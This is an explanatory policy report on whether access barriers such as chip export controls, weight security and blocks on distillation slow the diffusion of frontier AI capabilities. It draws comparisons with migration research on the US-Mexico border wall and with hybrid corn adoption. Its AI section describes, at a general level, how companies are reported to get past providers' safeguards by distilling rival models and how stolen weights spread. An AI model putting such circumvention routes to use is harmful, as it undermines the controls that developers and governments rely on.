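# Whether raising access costs slows the spread of frontier AI capabilities

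## What it means for a barrier to slow a capability's spread

Frontier AI capabilities are things that only the most capable AI models at a given time can do. Diffusion, the spread of a capability from those who first have it to others, has usually taken months or a few years in AI. Governments and AI companies have tried to slow it by making the most capable systems harder to get. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Companies guard the files that make up their models, turn away customers from some countries and limit some models to selected users. Each of these measures is a barrier because it raises access cost for some actors. Access cost includes the money, time and effort an actor must spend to use a capability, as well as the legal risk and risk of detection it must accept.

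Researchers have asked for decades whether such costs slow the movement of people across borders, the adoption of technologies that firms must build, and the spread of software that anyone can copy. The question is difficult for AI partly because supporters of a barrier may want different things from it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there had been very little agreement on the goal of the chip controls, and that people could support them without a clear view of how to tell whether they were working.

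### Models, weights and compute

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights by running large amounts of text and other data through a program that repeatedly adjusts them until the model's outputs are good. This takes processing power, or compute. Training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips running for weeks or months. Using the finished model also takes compute, much less for a single answer but a great deal for millions of users.

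Anyone with a model's weights and enough compute can run it. Most people who use frontier models have only hosted access, which means the model runs on its provider's computers and they send it requests through an app or a programming interface (API). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that the provider can update safety filters, monitor usage, revoke access or shut the system down. A developer who releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, gives up these powers and cannot recall the copies.

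### Buying, copying and rebuilding

An actor can gain a capability in three ways. It can buy access to a model that has it, obtain a copy of that model, or train its own model to reproduce the capability.

Buying access is usually the cheapest way to get a capability, since the customer doesn't need its own chips or engineers. Country blocks, identity checks and lists of approved users all make buying harder. Someone who gets around them through a reseller or a borrowed account spends extra money and effort, and may lose the account at any time.

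Copying means downloading weights that a developer has published, or stealing weights that it has not. The barriers to copying are the developer's internal security and its decision not to publish. They have to hold every time, because one theft can supply everybody. *Artificial Influence* (2023) contrasts weights, which a thief can copy across the whole internet, with a stolen centrifuge or a load of uranium ore, which nobody can copy. The thief also needs complements, the other things required to use a model, such as chips and skilled people. Restricting these can slow the capability's spread even after someone has copied the weights.

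Rebuilding a capability is the most expensive route to it, but the cost keeps falling. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) notes that developers often reproduce or improve on popular models within one or two years of release. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why with a simple model in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Hardware prices determine how many computing operations an investment of *i* dollars buys, and training methods determine how much performance those operations produce, so performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *f*ₕ stands for hardware and *f*ₐ for algorithms. Both functions improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less (which they call the access effect) and a given sum buys more performance (the performance effect). For example, the cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on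 a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Poorer actors therefore catch up with earlier frontier capabilities, but the richest benefit from the same improvements and can still reach new capabilities first.

A barrier on rebuilding works against this fall in cost. Suppose the cost of a certain performance halves every *h* months, and a barrier multiplies that cost by *m* for one follower. If the follower was already waiting for the cost to fall to its budget, it must wait another *h* × log₂(*m*) months. Pilz and colleagues cite a halving time of nine months for the compute that image recognition requires. At that pace, a barrier that doubles the cost adds nine months to the wait, and one that quadruples it adds eighteen. A follower that can afford the higher cost from the start does not wait at all. This calculation assumes that chips stay on sale at some price and that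 the barrier doesn't change the follower's rate of progress, and either assumption may fail.

A barrier aimed at one route can also make another harder. Distillation, training one model on another's answers, uses hosted access to help rebuild a capability. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI makes a weak guess, from patchy evidence, that distillation may cut the compute a follower needs several times over, but doubts that this makes up for a tenfold shortage of compute. If the guess is right, a company that detects and blocks distillers leaves followers needing more compute, which makes chips matter more.

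### Four possible effects

A barrier that raises the cost of access can reduce the number of actors who ever get a capability, delay when they get it, or send them to another route or supplier. It may also change nothing, if actors pay the higher cost and carry on as before. Different actors can respond in different ways to the same barrier.

An actor who looks elsewhere succeeds only if there is a substitute, meaning another model or route that provides an adequate version of the withheld capability. What counts as adequate varies with the task. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that when OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025, it scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model on practical biology questions relevant to weapons. Withholding only the closed model would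 have made little difference to anyone who wanted help with such questions.

A developer can also substitute one supplier for another. In November 2026 the Hong Kong news service etnet, citing Reuters and its unnamed sources, reported that the Beijing developer Moonshot AI had found it harder to gather training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and had begun to distil Google's and Meta's. The report, *智譜、月之暗面或推遲發布旗艦模型* (2026), adds that the safeguards had still slowed Moonshot. If the substitute is poor, the barrier delays the developer as well as diverting it. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek, which officials had encouraged to use Huawei's chips, failed to train a new model on them and postponed its release.

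Sellers who oppose a barrier often appeal to substitutes that may not exist. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Toner discussed reports of a very large sale of American chips to the United Arab Emirates. She objected to companies' argument that China will sell if the United States does not, because China could not make chips to match the offer.

An invented example shows the difference between fewer laboratories getting a capability and laboratories getting it later. A hundred laboratories want the capability, and ninety will eventually get it. The table shows how many have it at the end of each year, first without a barrier and then with one that delays every laboratory by a year.

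| Years since the capability appeared | Laboratories that have it, no barrier | Laboratories that have it, with the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 |
| 3 | 75 | 40 |
| 4 | 90 | 75 |
| 5 | 90 | 90 |

The policy failed if it was meant to keep laboratories from ever getting the capability, since ninety have it either way, but it succeeded if it was meant to delay them, since each got it a year later. A survey in year three would find that the barrier had cut the number of holders by almost half, while a survey in year five would find no effect. The total delay of ninety laboratory-years also doesn't show which laboratories waited. The total would be the same if forty-five laboratories had waited two years each and another forty-five had not waited at all. In that case, the policy would have missed its target if the laboratory that worried the government was among those that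 did not wait.

### Lag and delay

The delay a barrier causes is how much later an actor gets a capability than it would have without the barrier. People can observe lag, the time between a capability's first appearance and its appearance in a follower's model. If the barrier doesn't change the leader's own pace, the delay is L₁ − L₀, where L₁ is the lag with the barrier and L₀ is the lag that would have occurred without it. Because the barrier was in place, nobody can observe L₀. This is the counterfactual problem, and most disputes about whether AI barriers work are disagreements about what L₀ would have been.

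Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed the American frontier by seven months on average, with a minimum of four and a maximum of fourteen. How much barriers contributed to that average depends on how long the gap would have been without them. If it would have been two months, barriers added five. If it would have been seven, they added nothing. It might even have been nine, in which case barriers shortened the gap by two months, perhaps because scarcity drove Chinese engineers to cheaper methods that they would not otherwise have looked for. The observed average is consistent with all three possibilities, and the series begins after the chip rules did, so it can't show whether the gap changed when they were introduced.

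The trend in a follower's lag also does not settle whether a barrier works, because too many other things affect the lag. The German broadcaster DW wrote that China had gone from up to five years behind to just a few months (*US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground*, 2026). That could mean the barriers failed, or that the gap would have closed altogether without them. *Keeping up with the GPTs* discusses other influences on the lag, including the compute available for experiments and the final training run, ideas that leak or that rivals work out for themselves, the pay that draws researchers to one company or another, and distillation. Barriers also arrive together, so their effects are hard to separate. In late November 2026, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, named export controls, chip technology that was still maturing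 and a crackdown on distillation as pressures on the same laboratories.

People inside follower companies occasionally estimate how a barrier would affect their progress. According to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing. *미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄*, from the Korean broadcaster SBS, reports an estimate from within DeepSeek that a complete block on distillation would widen its gap to the best American models to nine months, from three to six, which implies a delay of three to six months. Both estimates make the relevant comparison, between outcomes with and without the barrier. But they are forecasts from unnamed sources, and they concern total cut-offs that might never happen.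 Moonshot's figure is also the time between its own releases, which does not directly measure its distance from the frontier.

Estimates of the lag depend on who measures it and which tests they use. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), put the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, while the tests DeepSeek chose put it about two months behind. CAISI gives each model an ability score and each test task a difficulty score, and the difference between the two determines the model's chance of success. The lag is the time since American models first reached the follower's ability. CAISI fixed its set of tests in advance and included some that are not public, so its figure is probably the better guide to general ability. Other measures show different trends, however. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* observes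 that the gap widens on CAISI's chart but stays roughly constant on an independent index, and suggests that the agency may have a political agenda. Britain's AI Security Institute, as reported in NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, found that the gap for open-weight Chinese models had narrowed to four to seven months, from six to ten for most of 2025.

The lag also differs by capability. Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped a popular coding leaderboard in July 2026. That same month, the British and American institutes tested it on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Someone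 worried about cyberattacks and someone worried about commercial competition could therefore rightly give different lags for the same model.

### Which follower, and how much AI

A follower country with a tenth of its rival's chips might match the rival's best model but still serve far fewer users and run far fewer experiments. A chip barrier could therefore limit how much AI the follower uses in its economy or army without changing the lag between the two countries' best models, so comparing test scores would not show this effect.

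Whether the follower is a state, a small group or a single person matters just as much. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes policies that target the frontier from policies that target a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. She argues that export controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. A state in a race needs the current frontier, which keeps getting more expensive, while a terrorist group needs a fixed level of capability, whose price collapses. The hardware required often goes from a world-class cluster to a good gaming computer within a couple of years. Blocks on hosted access, by contrast, may well hinder individuals more than states, because a state can buy access through foreign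 companies, while a lone user might give up.

### What delay is for, and what it costs

Toner calls the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its general availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can repair software, improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, or stockpile protective equipment. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) makes a similar case from computer security, where researchers keep a newly discovered flaw quiet until the affected company has had time to issue a patch. On this view, a barrier that only delays a capability's spread can be a complete success if someone uses the time to prepare. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) therefore urges more work on adaptation to complement restrictions on models.

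Governments may also want a delay so they can negotiate or keep a military lead. A few months may be enough to patch one set of flaws but not to agree on a treaty, and keeping a lasting lead requires a new delay with each generation of models.

Barriers also hinder people they were not meant to stop. Outside researchers who check models for dangers need deep access to them, sometimes including the ability to retrain them, and *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) acknowledges that such access raises the risk of leaks and theft. Companies in allied countries may lose a supplier. Defenders may also have to wait, and delaying attackers by a year achieves very little if the people who patch hospital software are delayed by a year too.

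A barrier becomes more burdensome to enforce the longer it has to delay a capability's spread. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear nonproliferation has taken a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation, even though the technology depends on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. A given AI capability needs less hardware every year. Toner worries that a regime meant to withhold it indefinitely would have to watch more and more people, with less and less effect.

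## The US–Mexico border: what migration research says about obstacles and flows

Economists often study movement between places with a gravity model, an equation that predicts the flow between two places from how large or attractive they are and how hard it is to move between them. For migration, the model can estimate how many fewer people come when moving gets harder. The border between the United States and Mexico is a good place to test it. The United States spent decades adding patrols there and then, between 2007 and 2010, built 548 miles of wall and fence. Mexican surveys and consular records show where many of the migrants came from, where they crossed and where they settled.

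### The gravity equation

The equation rests on a model of individual choice that Beine, Bertoli and Fernández-Huertas Moraga (2014) describe in *A practitioners' guide to gravity models of international migration*. A person compares all the places where they might live, including home. Each place has a value that depends on the income and other attractions it offers, minus the cost of getting there, plus a random part that stands for personal tastes and circumstances. The person chooses the place with the highest value. If the random part follows a certain convenient distribution, the number of people who move from one place to another, divided by the number who stay, depends only on the difference in value between the two places and the cost of the move. Taking logarithms produces an equation that researchers can fit to data. A simple version is:

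log *M*ᵢⱼ = log *S*ᵢ + α log(*W*ⱼ/*W*ᵢ) − β log *D*ᵢⱼ + γ log *N*ᵢⱼ − θ log *C*ᵢⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

- *M*ᵢⱼ is the number of people who move from place *i* to place *j* in a year, and *S*ᵢ is the number who stay in *i*.
- *W*ⱼ and *W*ᵢ are typical incomes in the two places.
- *D*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them.
- *N*ᵢⱼ is the number of people from *i* who already live in *j*, the migrants' network.
- *C*ᵢⱼ is the cost that border policy imposes, such as the price of a visa or a smuggler's fee.
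- *e*ᵢⱼ is everything the equation leaves out.

The Greek letters are elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity that results from a one per cent change in another. If θ is 0.5, a one per cent rise in the crossing cost reduces the flow by about half a per cent. For larger changes, multiplying the cost by *x* multiplies the flow by *x*^(−θ), as long as the number who stay hardly changes.

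Suppose 10,000 people a year leave a Mexican region for Texas, and the cost of crossing rises by half, from $2,000 to $3,000. If θ is 0.5, the new flow is 10,000 × 1.5^(−0.5), or about 8,200 people. If θ is 2, it is about 4,400. If θ is 0.5, α is 1, and wages in Texas also rise by 22 per cent relative to wages in the region, the higher wages cancel the effect of the higher cost, and 10,000 people come as before. Without the cost increase, about 12,200 would have come, but someone who only counted arrivals would conclude that the increase had no effect.

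Differences in income between countries are among the most reliable predictors of migration, according to Beine and colleagues. Higher wages at home reduce the gain from leaving, but they also help poor people pay for the journey, so a poor country that gets richer may send more migrants. Visa requirements between particular pairs of countries also have a significant effect, as do migrant networks, which reduce the cost of moving, especially for unskilled migrants. For example, in the records used in *Border Walls* (Allen, Dobbin and Morten, 2018), 71 per cent of migrants from the Yucatán Peninsula, in the far south of Mexico, go to California, almost the same share as from Baja California, which borders it.

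### Multilateral resistance

Migration between two places also depends on where else migrants could go. Economists call the influence of these alternatives multilateral resistance. A barrier at one destination can increase flows to others, so a researcher who looks only at that destination will overstate how many people stayed home.

Suppose 800 of a town's 1,000 workers stay, 100 go to city A and 100 go to city B. A new barrier halves the attraction of A. In the simplest gravity model, the people who give up A divide between staying and going to B in proportion to how many people had already chosen each, so 842 stay, 53 go to A and 105 go to B. Nearly everyone who gives up A stays at home, because most people were already staying.

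Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and it is often unrealistic. Someone who has decided to look for work in Houston may consider Dallas a much better substitute than staying in the village. If 40 of the 47 people who gave up A went to B and only seven stayed, total migration would fall by seven instead of 42. Using B as a comparison group would then add to the error, because the barrier that reduced A's numbers would also have raised B's.

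### Patrols, smugglers and return

The United States began to expand border enforcement after a 1986 immigration law, and did so much faster after it launched large operations in El Paso and San Diego in 1993 and 1994. Most undocumented migrants hired guides, known as coyotes, to take them across. In *Effects of enforcement on illegal markets* (2008), the economist Christina Gathmann combined data on individual migrants with enforcement statistics, and used the guides' fees to measure how much harder crossing had become. She found that tighter enforcement had raised fees by only 17 per cent and left demand for guides unchanged. It had also moved crossings to remote places, where the journey was longer and more likely to be fatal.

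The fee is therefore only part of the increase in access cost. In an earlier draft, Gathmann (2004) estimated that the cost of going around the patrols was three times the direct effect on fees. Fees in that draft rose by no more than 30 per cent over fifteen years, while enforcement more than tripled, which implies an elasticity of fees with respect to enforcement of at most 0.24. Gathmann also described demand for guides as sensitive to price in the draft, but found no change in demand in the published article. Neither result on demand shows directly how many migrants gave up, because people who would once have crossed alone also hire guides when the crossing gets harder.

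The sociologist Douglas Massey and his colleagues Jorge Durand and Karen Pren looked at the whole journey, including whether migrants went home again. They used life histories that the Mexican Migration Project had collected from households in Mexico, and related each step of the journey to the Border Patrol's budget, with controls for the migrants' characteristics and economic conditions. Massey's summary for the Cato Institute of their 2016 study contains these figures:

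| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share crossing at the traditional places in California and Texas | 70% (1988) | 25% (2010) |
| Average guide's fee, in constant dollars | about $550 (1989) | $2,700 (2010) |
| Chance of capture on a crossing attempt | 0.21 (1989) | 0.44 (2009) |
| Chance of getting in eventually | close to 1 (to 1998) | 0.95 to 0.98 (1999–2008) |
| Predicted chance of going home within a year | about 0.45 (to 1984) | 0.17 (2010) |

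The chance of capture on each attempt doubled, from 0.21 to 0.44, but almost everyone still got in, because the Border Patrol usually escorted Mexicans back across the border without formal deportation and they could try again. If the chance of capture on each attempt is *p* and a migrant makes *n* independent attempts, the chance of getting in is 1 − *pⁿ*, which is 0.96 for four attempts at the higher capture rate. For someone who keeps trying until they succeed, the rise in *p* increases the average number of attempts from about 1.3 to 1.8. Massey and colleagues found that more enforcement did raise the chance of capture, but that migrants paid higher fees for better guides, which offset much of the increase.

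The researchers argue that enforcement backfired because it discouraged migrants from returning home. Before the build-up, most migrants were men who worked in the United States temporarily. Once crossing became expensive and dangerous, workers who went home for the winter had to pay and take the risk again in spring, so more stayed in the United States and brought their families. The undocumented population grew from three million in 1986 to twelve million in 2008. Princeton University's *Tighter enforcement along the U.S.-Mexico border backfired, researchers find* (2016) reports Massey's estimate that the United States spent $35 billion on border enforcement between 1986 and 2010, while the undocumented population's net growth rate doubled.

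A barrier can reduce arrivals and still enlarge the population it was meant to limit if it also makes people less likely to leave. If *A* people arrive each year and a share *r* of those present leaves each year, the population settles at *A*/*r*. With 100 arrivals a year, it settles at 222 people when *r* is 0.45 and at 588 when *r* is 0.17. At the lower departure rate, arrivals would have to fall by 62 per cent to keep the population at 222. These values of *r* are based on real figures that cover only the first year after a first trip, so the calculation illustrates the mechanism and does not estimate the actual population.

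Other surveys also show a decline in return migration. The Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC) found that 30 per cent of recent migrants in a 1992 survey had gone back to Mexico within a year, compared with 22 per cent in 1997 and 11 per cent in 2000. It also found that over the late 1990s the probability of a first migration fell by only one per cent, while the probability that experienced crossers would go again rose by six per cent.

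Massey and colleagues' estimates of what caused these changes are less certain than the changes themselves. The Border Patrol's budget has only one value a year for the whole border, and it rose through most of the period, so their estimates of enforcement's effect may include the effects of other things that rose at the same time. They used a statistical instrument to reduce this risk. Their account of fees is also hard to reconcile with Gathmann's. In their series, the average fee had more than tripled by 2000, and they attribute most of that rise to enforcement, while Gathmann attributes a much smaller increase to enforcement.

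### Two estimates of the wall's effect

The Secure Fence Act of 2006 allowed a sharper test because fence construction reached different places at different times. Feigenberg used this variation and Mexican survey data in *Fenced Out* (2020) to estimate that construction in a municipality reduced migration by 27 per cent among its own residents and 15 per cent among residents of adjacent municipalities. Migration from communities away from the border fell by up to 35 per cent, depending on how many of their migrants' usual crossing places had been fenced. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Building barriers* (2020), Feigenberg said the size of the effect had surprised him. He roughly estimated that the fence cost about as much per migrant deterred as hiring more border agents would have.

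Treb Allen, Cauê Dobbin and Melanie Morten studied the same wall with consular records. Mexican consulates issue identity cards to citizens living in the United States without asking for proof of legal status, and the records show the holder's birthplace in Mexico and county of residence. With data on 5.7 million migrants, the team could follow flows between particular Mexican municipalities and particular American labour markets. One version of the paper estimates this gravity equation:

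log *M*ᵢⱼₜ = β(*post*ₜ × Δ log *T*ᵢⱼ) + γᵢₜ + δⱼₜ + λᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼₜ

Here *M*ᵢⱼₜ is the flow from municipality *i* to destination *j* in year *t*, and *post*ₜ is 0 in 2006 and 1 in 2010. *T*ᵢⱼ is the length of the cheapest overland route that avoids a wall, so Δ log *T*ᵢⱼ measures how much the new construction lengthened the journey. γᵢₜ controls for anything that changed migration from a municipality to all destinations alike, such as a local drought. δⱼₜ does the same for a destination, such as a collapse in construction jobs in Phoenix, and λᵢⱼ controls for permanent links between the two places. The coefficient β measures whether flows fell more between places whose route lengthened more.

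These controls remove most of the effect of the recession that began in 2007, but they also remove any general fall in migration from a municipality. The equation can therefore detect migrants changing destination but not a whole village deciding to stay at home. To measure that, the team compared total departures from municipalities with different exposure to the wall.

In *Border Walls*, Allen, Dobbin and Morten (2019) estimated that the choice of crossing route had an elasticity of 13.8 with respect to its cost. They estimated that a wall designed to stop people on foot made a route 15 per cent more expensive, which at that elasticity would cut its traffic by about 85 per cent relative to an open alternative. Because migrants could go around the wall, the average cost of getting from a Mexican municipality to an American destination rose by only 3.9 per cent. The choice of destination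 had an elasticity of 4.3, and the decision to migrate at all had an elasticity of 0.4 with respect to the overall value of migrating. The latter would have been 1 if people had been as ready to stay in Mexico as the simplest gravity model assumes. Overall, they estimated that the wall had reduced migration by about 46,000 people a year, some 5 per cent of the decline between 2005 and 2015.

That total has changed greatly between versions. Dartmouth (2018), the college where Allen teaches, announced an early estimate of 83,000 people, or 0.6 per cent of Mexican-born workers coming to the United States. In the working paper's current abstract, Allen and colleagues put the reduction at 300,000, about a third of the decline, and include the decision to migrate among the things the wall changed. The 2019 draft's estimate was sensitive to the response at home, and would have roughly doubled with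 an elasticity of 1 instead of 0.4. The figure of 0.4 is therefore a poor basis for claims that barriers hardly deter anyone. Both the 2019 draft and the current abstract report that migrants changed their routes and destinations.

### Why the studies disagree about deterrence

The revised estimate from Allen and colleagues is closer to Feigenberg's, though the two measure different things. Feigenberg estimates that migration fell by 27 per cent among people who lived where the fence was built, and by up to 35 per cent from places whose usual crossings it had closed. Neither figure measures the fall in Mexican migration as a whole, which also includes people whose routes barely changed.

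The two studies also deal with the recession differently. The number of recently arrived Mexican-born workers fell from 1.4 million in 2005 to 400,000 in 2015, and most of the fall would probably have happened without a wall. Allen and colleagues found that the government was more likely to build along parts of the border that the housing crash had hit harder. A study that doesn't fully separate the effects of the crash and the wall could therefore overstate how much the wall reduced migration. In the 2019 draft, they argued that their data on pairs of places let them separate the two effects and that Feigenberg's data did not.

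The team's consular card data have a weakness that his survey data may avoid. Migrants choose whether to apply for a card, and people who have lived in the United States for years apply as well as new arrivals. If the wall made settled migrants more anxious to have identification, the number of cards could rise while arrivals fell. The team controlled for differences in take-up between destinations and compared the records with American census data, but could not completely rule out changes in how many settled migrants applied.

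Massey and colleagues found that enforcement had no effect on whether men set out on a first trip, but they measured enforcement by spending on patrols, and only the last few years of their data, which run from 1970 to 2010, overlap with the new wall. They attribute the fall in departures after 1999 to ageing. Mexican women were having far fewer children, and the average age of workers who had never migrated rose from 23 in 1972 to 46 in 2010. Ageing could plausibly explain a long decline, but it doesn't rule out deterrence in the last few years. The probability that a migrant would eventually get in fell to 0.75 in 2010, which Massey discounts because almost nobody was trying to cross by then. But fewer people would also try to cross if the barrier had begun to work.

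The evidence indicates that the wall deterred some people, probably most strongly those whose usual crossing it closed. How much it reduced the total flow remains uncertain, because estimates of its share of the decline range from a twentieth to a third across successive versions of one careful study. It is better established that fewer migrants returned home and that migrants took longer detours.

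### Four kinds of substitution

The migration scholar Hein de Haas distinguishes four substitutions people make when a state restricts migration. They may go to or through a different place, enter under a different legal category, move at a different time, or stop going home.

The move into the Arizona desert is a substitution of place, and it led to more deaths. Border deaths rose from 67 in 1993 to 482 in 2005, and Massey and colleagues estimate that 5,119 fewer people would have died up to 2010 if the Border Patrol's budget had stayed at its 1986 level. *Border Walls and Death on the US–Mexico Border* compares the locations of deaths in Arizona before and after the Secure Fence Act, and finds a substantial increase afterwards, with clusters both near the new fencing and far from it.

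In the 1960s the United States ended a guest-worker agreement and limited immigration from the Western Hemisphere, and by 1976 Mexico had only 20,000 resident visas a year and no temporary work visas. Mexican workers kept coming, but without papers. By 1979, according to Massey and colleagues, annual arrivals were back at the levels of the late 1950s, and most workers still went home after a short stay. More recently, Schon and Leblang (2021), in *Why Physical Barriers Backfire*, found that physical barriers discourage return and increase asylum applications. Counting only unauthorised entries could therefore make a shift to asylum look like a fall in migration.

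Substitution in time usually means that people hurry to arrive before a restriction begins, though they may also wait in the hope that it will end. Either response can distort a comparison between the year before a rule and the year after. When people hurry, the year before includes some who would otherwise have come later, so the fall in arrivals looks larger than the lasting effect.

Mathias Czaika and de Haas found that visa requirements reduce departures as well as arrivals. Someone who struggled to get a visa, or who has overstayed one, has good reason not to leave if they might be unable to come back. Visa requirements therefore reduce the number of foreigners living in a country by less than they reduce arrivals, and a government that publishes only arrival figures will overstate the effect of its visa policy.

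People fleeing danger may respond less to barriers than people looking for work. In a brief for the Cato Institute, Nazli Avdan, Andrew Rosenberg and Christopher Gelpi report no evidence that border fences affected refugee flows between 1970 and 2015, though they note that their methods could have missed an effect. In the gravity equation, a refugee's gain from moving is very large, so a moderate additional obstacle leaves most of it intact.

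### What carries over to other flows

The border wall raised the cost of the average journey much less than it raised the cost of the routes it crossed, because other routes were open. Goods and services can be rerouted in much the same way, so how far a barrier raises the cost of access depends on the cheapest route that remains, which may be one that nobody used before the barrier existed.

A paid smuggling trade is also likely to appear wherever a government makes it hard to get something many people want. About 70 per cent of undocumented migrants used a guide to cross the border in the early 1970s, and all of them did by 2010. With a guide, crossing mainly requires money rather than local knowledge and nerve. The border then stops people who can't raise the fee, and they may not be the people the government most wanted to stop.

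Migrant networks weaken barriers over time, because people who have already crossed can tell others which route works, recommend a guide and lend them the fee. In the gravity equation, if γ and θ are both 0.5, a 50% larger network exactly offsets a 50% higher crossing cost. A barrier that discourages migrants from going home may enlarge the network and make later crossings easier. The same barrier should also deter more people if it is raised before a network forms than if it is raised afterwards.

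The border is a poor guide to the spread of things that can be copied, because one stolen file can supply everybody, whereas each migrant has to cross separately. A migrant who succeeds can help others to follow, but they must still make the journey themselves. If the same number of people set out, halving the share who eventually get in roughly halves the flow. Halving the chance of success on a single attempt reduces the flow much less when people can try again. With up to four attempts each, a fall in that chance from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces the share who get in from almost 100 per cent to 87 per cent.

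## Hybrid corn, imitated products and uranium centrifuges: how costs shape adoption

Each adopter of many technologies has to build the technology or learn to use it, just as each migrant has to make the journey. The gravity equation predicts yearly flows, while economists who study adoption usually track the share of possible users who have taken up a technology and how that share grows. A barrier can delay the start of adoption, slow it or stop it at a lower level. The best-known evidence on what causes such differences comes from American corn farmers in the 1930s and 1940s.

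### The adoption curve

Breeders make hybrid corn by fertilising plants with their own pollen for several years, which weakens them, and then crossing unrelated lines, which restores their vigour. Some crosses yield much more than ordinary corn. The method became practical after 1918, when Donald Jones of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station proposed a way to produce the seed in large quantities. Hybrids rose from 6 per cent of Iowa's corn acreage in 1935 to 90 per cent in 1940, but farmers in Georgia hardly used them until the late 1940s.

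The economist Zvi Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted the same S-shaped curve, the logistic, to 31 states and 132 smaller districts:

*P* = *K* / (1 + *e*^(−(*a* + *bt*)))

- *P* is the percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrids in year *t*.
- *K* is the ceiling, the percentage at which adoption finally settles.
- *b* is the speed of adoption.
- *a* places the curve in time, so together with *b* it determines when adoption starts.
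- *e* is a constant, about 2.718.

The percentage of adopters, *P*, grows by *bP*(*K* − *P*)/*K* a year, where *K* is the ceiling and *b* sets the speed. Growth is slow at first because *P* is small, fastest at half the ceiling, and slow again when few potential users remain. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, explained the speed in plainer terms: if everyone eventually adopts, the share takes four years to rise from 12 to 88 per cent when *b* is 1, and eight years when *b* is 0.5.

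Because the curve never reaches zero, Griliches dated the start of adoption from the year when *P* reached a tenth of *K*. By then, he argued, farmers could buy good hybrids in commercial quantities. The date fell an average of about two years after official yield tests first showed hybrids clearly ahead of ordinary corn.

An invented example shows how a barrier could change each of the three numbers. Without a barrier, the ceiling is 90 per cent of possible users, the speed is 1, and adoption reaches a tenth of the ceiling in year 0. One barrier postpones the start by two years, another halves the speed, and a third lowers the ceiling to 60 per cent. The table gives the percentage of possible users who have adopted.

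| Year | No barrier | Start two years later | Half the speed | Ceiling of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 41 | 9 | 21 | 27 |
| 4 | 77 | 41 | 41 | 52 |
| 6 | 88 | 77 | 62 | 59 |
| 10 | 90 | 90 | 85 | 60 |

Adoption in year 4 is 41 per cent with either a late start or a slower spread, but the two affect different people. The late start delays every adopter by two years. Halving the speed does not delay the first tenth of adopters, but adoption reaches half its ceiling 2.2 years late and nine-tenths of it 4.4 years late. A government that worries mainly about the most eager users would therefore gain little from a barrier that only slowed the spread. The lower ceiling permanently shuts out a third of the people who would otherwise have adopted, and a measure of delay would not count them.

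### Why Georgia came so long after Iowa

Griliches's estimates for four states show how much the three numbers varied. The last column follows from his formula.

| State | Start | Speed (*b*) | Ceiling (*K*) | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 100% | 4.3 |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 0.43 | 65% | 10.2 |
| Texas | 1944 | 0.55 | 78% | 8.0 |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 80% | 8.8 |

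On these estimates, Georgia reached half its ceiling about fourteen and a half years after Iowa did. A little over twelve of those years came from the later start, and only about two from slower adoption once the seed was on sale. Griliches warned against blaming southern farmers for the wait, since nobody sold them satisfactory hybrids before the mid-1940s.

Each corn hybrid suits a particular growing season and particular pests, so breeders had to develop new hybrids for each area rather than simply sell Iowa seed farther south. Griliches called hybrid corn the invention of a method of inventing. Seed companies went first where they expected the largest profits, usually places with a lot of corn on large farms. In the Corn Belt, salesmen who called on each farmer sold almost 90 per cent of the seed. Such visits would have cost far too much in the South, where farms were small and isolated,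 so farmers there had to buy seed from a store.

Public research stations could reduce seed companies' costs by breeding suitable lines and giving them away. Minnesota and Wisconsin began this work early and got hybrids sooner than the size of their corn crops would suggest. The Southeast got them later than its market would suggest, which Griliches attributed to the late start of the region's research stations and to obstacles that private seed companies faced there. Those obstacles are the closest thing in this case to a deliberate barrier, and they delayed farmers' access to hybrids by discouraging the companies that would have supplied them.

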